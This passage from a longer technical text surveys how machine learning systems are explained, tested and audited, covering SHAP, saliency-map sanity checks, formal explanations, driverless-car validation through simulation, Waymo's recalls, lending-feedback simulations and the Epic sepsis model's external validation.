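Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. The rival loan model ignores history, but history and income are closely correlated in the bank's records, so a good history raises an applicant's expected income and, with it, the expected score. SHAP would then attribute part of the decision to history, which the model never used. Treating the inputs as independent avoids this, but it requires running the model on combinations of income and history that hardly any real applicant has.

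Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computation, because 30 inputs have about a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a regression like LIME's with different weights. However, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, note that SHAP can take several hours to explain a model's overall behaviour, while the mobile networks they study need decisions within milliseconds to seconds.

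### Explanations that survive the loss of the model

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most to the decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Other kinds process the gradient further to get a cleaner picture. Researchers often judged these maps by eye and found them convincing when they outlined the object in the photograph, such as a bird.

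Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that do not depend on how the maps look. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the map at each stage. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned nothing general about what the images show, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

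Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using any trained model. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The bird's shape remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original signs. A person looking at the map could easily miss this change.

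The randomisation test also has weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its results depend on the images and the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. The test also works better for rejecting methods than for approving them, since a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong. Researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image model and reports that they change greatly when the weights are random.

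### Explanations that shift while the answer stays put

Explanations, like the classifiers themselves, turned out to be vulnerable to small changes in the input. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for changes that would alter the explanation but not the label. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, changing no pixel by more than 8 brightness steps.

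Even after random changes of this size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still among the top 1,000. Deliberate changes altered the explanations much more. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the explanation now pointed to a cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested a method that explains a decision by naming the training images that influenced it most. After a deliberate change, only two of the five most influential images were still in the top five.

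LIME has the same problem, although it doesn't use gradients. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight random noise to handwritten digits and found that LIME's explanations changed considerably, while the classifier's confidence hardly moved.

Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that both gradient maps of the truck may be correct, in the sense that each shows how sensitive the network is at one exact input. The network itself responds differently to two inputs that look identical to a person. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still be a poor guide to similar cases, which is a serious limitation for a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy. The loan model doesn't have this problem, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

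### What attributions cannot tell a user

People often use the numbers from SHAP to answer questions such as whether a higher income would improve the result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that these numbers are not always enough to answer such questions. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a linear method bases each input's contribution only on that input's function.

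A change to the loan model shows how the proof works. In the original model, income adds 1.0 to the score at the baseline of 0.5 and 1.2 at the applicant's 0.6, and the amount keeps rising with income. Suppose that in another model income adds 1.0 at 0.5, 1.3 at 0.55 and 1.2 at 0.6, and the amount keeps falling after that. SHAP gives income +0.2 in both models, because it compares only the baseline and the applicant's actual income. If his income rises to 0.62, his score goes up by 0.04 in the original model and down by 0.04 in the other.

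Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any question about how a model behaves near an input, provided that the possible models include bent lines like this one, as neural networks do. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. A Shapley value near zero can also hide an effect, so it does not show that a feature has none. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took such values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

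The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular data, including credit approvals, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each set and used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they describe how the model behaves near the input. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

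The remedy is to test the model directly. To find out whether more income would help an applicant, the bank can run the model with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for ten pixels and a network whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Testing a single input takes little computation, so a bank that advises rejected applicants has little reason to rely on SHAP instead.

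### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models after the fact is a mistake when their decisions seriously affect people's lives. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user can't tell which. She wanted developers to build models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

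Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never uses it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. A readable three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well.

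Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results led to larger gains, because it exposed faults in the data. She suspects that black boxes often persist for commercial reasons, since a company can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can apply.

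Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age, income or past offences, and weaker for tasks where no readable model performs as well as an opaque one. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make parts of vision networks readable without losing accuracy. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. The same is true of language, and researchers who want to understand language models have turned to the activations inside them.

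The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. A bank with three meaningful inputs should try a readable model first, but a developer of image classifiers or chatbots doesn't have that choice. Readability also makes faults easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them. The readable loan model, for example, still lends to the same person repeatedly.

As a compromise, Soundrarajan and colleagues used a readable model to check an opaque one. The opaque model is a controller that divides a mobile network's capacity among three kinds of traffic every quarter of a second. The checker uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, to infer the kind of traffic a user has and flag cases that don't fit. It was right for 82% of samples with one version of the controller and 91% with another. It is fast enough to run alongside the controller, but Rudin's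 point about the remaining tenth applies here too, because some of the alarms will be the checker's mistakes.

### Explanations with a guarantee

Logical methods can explain an opaque model's decisions without replacing the model, and the explanations are guaranteed to be correct for that model. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for a set of inputs that is sufficient for the decision, meaning that if these inputs keep their values, changing the others can't change the output. The set is minimal if removing any input from it makes it insufficient.

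For the applicant who scored 0.8, we can find the sufficient sets by holding some inputs at his values and setting the rest to the worst values between 0 and 1:

| Inputs held at his values | Lowest possible score | Approval guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| income, history | 0.2 | yes |
| income, debt | 0.3 | yes |
| history, debt | −0.4 | no |
| income | −0.3 | no |
| history | −1.0 | no |
| debt | −0.9 | no |

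The minimal sufficient sets are {income, history} and {income, debt}. Each is a kind of certificate that the decision will stay the same if the inputs in the set keep their values, whatever values the other inputs take.

The applicant may also want to know which changes could lose him the loan. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines the matching kind of explanation as a minimal set of inputs whose change can reverse the decision. These sets can be found from the same table, because changing a set of inputs can reverse the decision exactly when holding all the others fixed fails to guarantee it. Changing income alone can reverse the approval, since holding history and debt fixed does not guarantee it. Changing only history or only debt cannot reverse it, but changing both can. The minimal sets are therefore {income} and {history,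 debt}. An adversary could reverse the decision by changing the inputs in either set, if there were no limit on the size of the change.

Each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a family, and it is minimal if none of its members can be left out. To hit both {income} and {history, debt}, a set must contain income and either history or debt, so the minimal hitting sets are {income, history} and {income, debt}. In the other direction, {income} hits both of these sufficient sets. A hitting set without income needs history to hit the first and debt to hit the second, which gives {history, debt}.

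Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that this always holds, using a result that Raymond Reiter had developed in the 1980s for diagnosing faults. Part of the reason is that a sufficient set and a reversing set must share at least one member. If they did not, someone could hold the first fixed while changing the second, and the output would have to both stay the same and change. In practice, a program that can find either kind of explanation can also produce the other.

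The applicant's history appears in both kinds of set here, although SHAP gave it 0. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal reversing set. SHAP's zero means only that the applicant's history equals the baseline. If he took it to mean that his history was irrelevant, he might let it get worse, and he could then lose the loan if his debt rose at the same time. Such conflicts may not be typical, because Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between SHAP's results and the reversing sets in their experiments.

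### How far the guarantees reach

To find one minimal sufficient set, the 2018 method frees each input in turn and uses a solver to check whether the inputs still held guarantee the output. If they do, the input stays free, and otherwise the method holds it again. The result depends on the order. For the loan applicant, freeing history first leaves {income, debt}, and freeing debt first leaves {income, history}. The method needs only one proof per input, but finding the smallest sufficient set can take exponentially many.

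Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For tables with 9 to 32 inputs, an explanation usually took less than a second. For handwritten digits, it took about 53 seconds and kept, on average, 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. An explanation that long is correct but of little use to a person. When the program started at the top left corner, it discarded the top of the image and kept the bottom, which did not show what made the digit a 3. No search for a smallest set of pixels finished within an hour.

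Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but explanations require more work from them than certificates do. Explaining a decision about a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take 50,176 proofs, one per pixel, and most of these would leave many pixels free to take any value. Even when each pixel could change only very slightly, the best verifier of 2026 left many problems on small vision transformers unsolved. A developer can make each proof easier by letting the freed inputs change only slightly, but this weakens the explanation.

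For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can compute all the reversing sets in time polynomial in the size of the tree. For neural networks, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends finding reversing sets and then their smallest hitting set, which is often quicker than searching for the smallest explanation directly. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can find it in practice.

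*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) relaxes the guarantee by extending both kinds of explanation to probabilistic versions, which need not hold for every possible input. In the loan case, income alone does not guarantee approval. But if history and debt are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an income of 0.6 leads to approval 95.5% of the time. "His income was high enough" is a shorter explanation and much easier to use, but it fails in the other 4.5% of cases, and the percentage is only as accurate as the assumption about how history and debt vary.

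### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation helps only if it leads people to make better decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this with 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. They deliberately built a bad classifier for wolves and huskies by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The students saw ten of its predictions, eight correct, and 10 of the 27 said they trusted it. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

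The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The classifier had one glaring fault, and the students knew enough to recognise it. The study included no good classifier for comparison, so the explanations might have made the students more suspicious of any model. It also had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. And the students reported whether they trusted the model, whereas an overseer has to identify which decisions are wrong.

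Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has since made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which human overseers missed wrong outputs or introduced errors and biases of their own. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. They say only that explainability, along with information about risks and uncertainty, "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight, which is not evidence that explanations make overseers better at catching errors.

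Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. They say that catching an error depends on whether it can be detected, whether the overseer can recognise it and whether the available remedy works. An explanation can help with the first two at most, and only for some errors. A loan officer who learns that income contributed +0.2 can see that the decision relied on income, but she still needs a payslip to check whether the applicant overstated it.

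## Testing machines in simulated worlds, 2016 to 2026

An explanation deals with a decision a model has already made. The developer of a self-driving car also needs to know, before letting passengers in, how often the car's decisions will lead to a crash. The obvious way to find out is to drive the car and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the car would have to drive.

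Their benchmark was the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Call this rate λ (lambda), so that λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A car with exactly this rate has a chance of (1 − λ)ⁿ, or almost exactly e^(−λn), of driving n miles without a death. To claim with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than the benchmark, the developer needs a death-free run so long that a car at the benchmark would have only a 1 in 20 chance of managing it:

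e^(−λn) = 1/20

n = ln(20) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, using the same formula with one failure allowed.

Even then, the developer has only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the rate to within 20%, the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Two aerospace papers had made the argument more than two decades earlier, and Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous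 Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, was disappointed that the report cites neither.

In 2016, Google's project, which became the robotaxi company Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. By February 2026 it had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to Waymo (2026). If none of those miles had involved a death, they would support the benchmark claim with about 89% confidence. The evidence on injuries is already stronger. Over 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023, Waymo's cars were in 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for a benchmark of human drivers.

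But the cars were carrying passengers on many of those miles, and Waymo kept changing the software. A developer deciding whether to release next month's version can't wait for it to drive 275 million miles. The developer can instead use simulation to search for failures directly and to estimate how often they would happen.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and others introduced in 2015, searches in simulation for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Probability matters because a tester can make almost any simulated vehicle crash, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into it at the last moment, and such a crash teaches the developer little. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the full method and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems.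 The same family includes the ACAS Xu networks, on which verifiers have proved safety properties.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Here the program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as the wind or what the pilots do. Its reward has three parts:

- at each step, ln p, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose
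- at the end, a fixed bonus if the run ended in a failure
- at the end, a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it did not

The penalty guides the search towards near misses before it has found any failure. The logarithms make the search favour likely events, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, if a run fails after two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, the logarithms add up to −4.6. If another run fails after one disturbance with a probability of 0.001 and one with a probability of 0.5, they add up to −7.6. The first run is 20 times as likely, so it gets a higher reward.

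The US aviation regulator had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that hid its internal state. Lee and colleagues worked around this by having the search choose only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising one and vary what came next without seeing inside the system. ISO/IEC's draft on verification recommends simulation partly because it allows this kind of black-box access.

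In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 in which they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Ordinary random sampling found none in the same computing time. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 such cases. In some of these, ACAS X instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

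Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They simulated 27,000 paths for each case and found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. A developer can use the same comparison to check whether a software update has introduced new faults.

None of these counts is a failure rate. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose encounters that were likely to go wrong and then steered them towards failure, so 18 in 100 doesn't measure how often pilots would meet such a situation. The other 82 encounters may also contain failures that the search missed. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found more probable failures when a neural network guided the search, but the same limits apply.

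### Estimating how often failures happen

To get a rate from a simulator that has been made unusually dangerous, the developer has to correct for the danger. Importance sampling is the standard way. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. The estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where the sum covers n runs of the altered simulator and I is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Each crash thus counts for less the more the simulator has exaggerated its chances.

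Suppose that the car ahead brakes hard on 1 trip in 10,000, that the tested car then hits it 1% of the time, and that it never crashes otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million trips, so a direct simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce 100 crashes. If the car ahead instead brakes hard on half of all simulated trips, 20,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, from 5,000 times fewer trips.

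The example was easy because we knew what makes the car crash. In real traffic, danger usually comes from a particular combination of several vehicles' movements. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that it was enough to make other vehicles behave badly at a few well-chosen moments and let them drive normally the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning can in principle choose those moments, but nearly every moment of driving is uneventful, and the few informative ones get lost among the rest.

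Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up what was left. On a simulated two-lane highway this meant discarding 99.78% of all time steps. They then compared the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with and without the trained traffic:

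| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

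On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles, so it could crash without damage. The larger reductions there are impressive, but checking them directly would mean driving a car round a track 25 million times, which is not feasible. The two-lane result is better supported because Feng and colleagues ran 234 million direct simulations of that highway and got matching crash rates, including for separate types of crash.

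Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in the normal traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. The crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate an average, so the estimate needed about 290 crashes, compared with 30 for direct simulation.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results from the simulated normal traffic. They may still differ from the results in real traffic. In the braking example, if drivers really brake hard on 1 trip in 5,000, the estimate is half the true rate, and running more trips makes it more precise without correcting the error. The altered simulator must also give every event that could cause a crash some chance of occurring. Feng and colleagues concentrated on road shape and moving vehicles, and left out weather and temporary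 changes to the road, so their estimate excludes crashes that depend on those.

### What makes a simulator credible

A simulator has to reproduce what the car's sensors would output. If it gives the car the exact position of every object, it tests how the car plans its route but not whether the car would detect the objects. Lee and colleagues assumed noiseless sensors, which probably made the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X perform somewhat better in simulation than it would in flight.

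Waymo tests its cars over billions of simulated miles and has built a generative model, the Waymo World Model, to produce the scenes. The model is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large collection of videos. It generates camera images and matching data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a written instruction, or turn someone's dashcam video into a simulated drive. They have also simulated events that the fleet has rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant.

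The convincing look of the generated scenes is weak evidence that a car would respond to them as it would to real ones. Image classifiers can change their answer because of differences that no person would see, and a generated scene could differ from a real one in this way. Waymo's description of the model gives examples of its realism but no measurement of whether the car detects the same objects, or brakes at the same moment, in a generated scene as in a real one.

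The other road users have to behave realistically too. A developer can get real behaviour by replaying a recorded drive, much as chatbot developers replay real conversations, but the recorded drivers cannot react to anything new. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car behind follows its recorded path and hits the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Waymo reports that purely reconstructed scenes also break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured the missing parts. Its generated scenes avoid this and let engineers choose where other vehicles go, but engineers or a model must then determine how those drivers would respond.

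Wrong assumptions about people can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obeyed an instruction after exactly five seconds, or three for a later one, which made them more reliable than real pilots. But the simulator left out the early warnings that make real pilots more careful, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced are even rarer in practice than in the simulation.

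The best way to check a simulator is to compare it with real driving. A developer can recreate drives that the car has made and see whether the simulated car detects objects, brakes and steers as the real one did. The developer can also compare how often close calls happen in simulation and in traffic, since serious crashes are too rare to compare. Agreement on ordinary drives justifies some trust in simulations of ordinary drives, but much less in simulations of events that almost never happen, such as meeting an elephant on the road. Simulation is most useful for these rare events, but developers have hardly any road data on them to check it against.

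### The rules of 2026

Regulators have now made this credibility a legal matter. On 24 June 2026 the vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, No. 185. According to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States backed the framework, which was expected to enter into force in late July.

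According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation calls for virtual, track and real-world testing. The manufacturer must also show that its test methods are credible. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet "strict credibility criteria". The manufacturer then combines the results into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, monitor vehicles in service and report what goes wrong.

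This is a sensible response to the mileage problem. No single test can show that a driverless car is safe enough, so the rules require several kinds of evidence, with collection continuing after release. The weak point is that a safety case depends on the competence of the people who examine it, and few authorities can yet have the expertise to judge whether a generative simulator is credible. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

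### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Waymo's failures to stop for school buses show that a fault can persist through testing, release and even repair. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's robotaxis drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo changed the software, said that the new version was fully deployed by 17 November 2025, and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

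On 6 November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, so the fix had not ended the problem. The later incidents don't prove that the new software was worse, because the period after the fix was long, the fleet was growing, and people had started to watch for the problem.

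Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still break a rule that protects children, because a car can pass many stopped school buses before a child steps out. The developer therefore needs to test whether its cars obey the rule, using different kinds of bus, partly hidden stop arms and awkward junctions, and count every failure to stop.

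Temporary road closures have caused similar trouble. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled the vehicles in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three had entered closed construction zones on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while another report gives 3,871.

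A car that was tested in simulation may fail on the road for several reasons. Perhaps nobody thought to simulate the situation, or the simulated cones and stop arms were easier to recognise than real ones. The car may also have failed in simulation, but so rarely that the developer accepted the risk. Each problem needs a different fix, and an outside investigator needs the developer's test records to work out which one occurred.

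### Lending over many rounds

Waymo's simulators cover drives that last minutes, but a lending model changes people's circumstances over years, and those changes alter the applications it receives later. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated such effects in three deliberately simple settings, including a bank. The bank's applicants belong to two groups, one of which starts with lower credit scores. Repaying a loan raises an applicant's score, and defaulting lowers it.

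Researchers compared a simulated bank that maximises profit with one that also follows a fairness rule called equality of opportunity. Under this rule, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The rule gave the worse-off group more loans, but over many rounds it widened the gap in credit between the groups.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's history by 0.1 and defaulting lowers it by 0.2. Someone who repays with probability p can then expect a change of

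0.1p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.3p − 0.2

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Let members of group A repay 90% of the time and members of group B 60%. If the bank lends only to group A, that group's average history rises by 0.07 per round and group B's stays where it is. If a fairness rule makes the bank lend to both, group B gets loans it would otherwise have been refused, but its average history falls by 0.02 per round. The gap now grows by 0.09 per round instead of 0.07.

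The result depends heavily on the penalty for defaulting. If a default lowers history by only 0.1, the expected change is 0.2p − 0.1, and lending helps both groups, raising group A's history by 0.08 per round and group B's by 0.02. The gap grows by 0.06 per round with the rule and 0.08 without it, so the rule now slows the widening.

A simulation like this can provide a counterexample to the claim that a rule which is fair in every decision must reduce inequality in the long run. It can also show which assumptions the answer depends on, and so what a bank should measure first. It can't forecast what will happen to a real town's borrowers, because nobody has a record of social behaviour comparable to the driving data Feng and colleagues used to build their traffic. People also respond to lending rules in ways the simulation leaves out, such as going to another lender or overstating their income.

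A bank can collect some of the missing numbers. It can follow its borrowers' credit records to learn how much a default harms them. To learn about the people it normally refuses, it would have to lend to a few of them at random and see what happens.

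## From one-off audits to continuous monitoring, 2018 to 2024

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of whether something complies with set standards. A bank that wants to know how its loans affect borrowers has to keep collecting records for as long as it uses its lending model. Accountants reached a similar view about their own work decades ago. Auditors of company accounts traditionally ran many of their tests once a year, which left a long time for errors to build up in computer systems that process transactions every day.

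*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) describes an alternative to one-off audits that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the company's internal auditors. It compared numbers from the regular reports of a large computer system, such as one for telephone billing, with set standards. This was an early form of continuous auditing, the practice of checking a system against set criteria repeatedly or constantly while it is in use.

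*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes a check on a billing system. The amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed the data checks, plus or minus any change in the value of invoices held back. If $10 million of invoices come in, $0.2 million fail the checks and the stock of held invoices falls by $0.1 million, the bills should total $9.9 million. If the actual total differs too much from the expected one, the system raises an alarm. Minor alarms go to operating staff and serious ones to top management. Yearly tests could now run daily, and the auditor had to step in only when something looked wrong. It was hard to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm, and Vasarhelyi thought that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the thresholds.

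AI audits have largely followed the older, one-off form of auditing. Verma and colleagues cite work that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others published in 2020 on internal audits, in which a company's own team checks a product's code, training data and model quality before the company decides whether to release it. Outsiders tend not to see such audits as independent, and companies rarely share the results. External audits, by researchers, audit firms or the bodies that assess some high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, are more credible. But if an external audit starts only after release, harm may have spread before the auditors find it.

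Daily checks are also harder for a predictive model than for a billing system. The correct total on a bill can be calculated the same day from the billing rule, but a hospital has no equation for working out which of today's patients will fall ill.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It is a regression model, which weights its inputs and adds them up, much like the loan model.

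Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötleş and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Sepsis occurred in 843 of the stays with alerts (12%), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model caught only 183 cases of sepsis in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

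The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose mainly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), co-author Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought this definition had little clinical use, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

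Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reported Epic's response. The company objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms, and cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with 4% lower sepsis mortality. The threshold objection is weak because Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, a higher one would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The mortality figure matters more to patients, but an association does not by itself show that the model reduced deaths.

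Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and calculated the AUC in three ways:

| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
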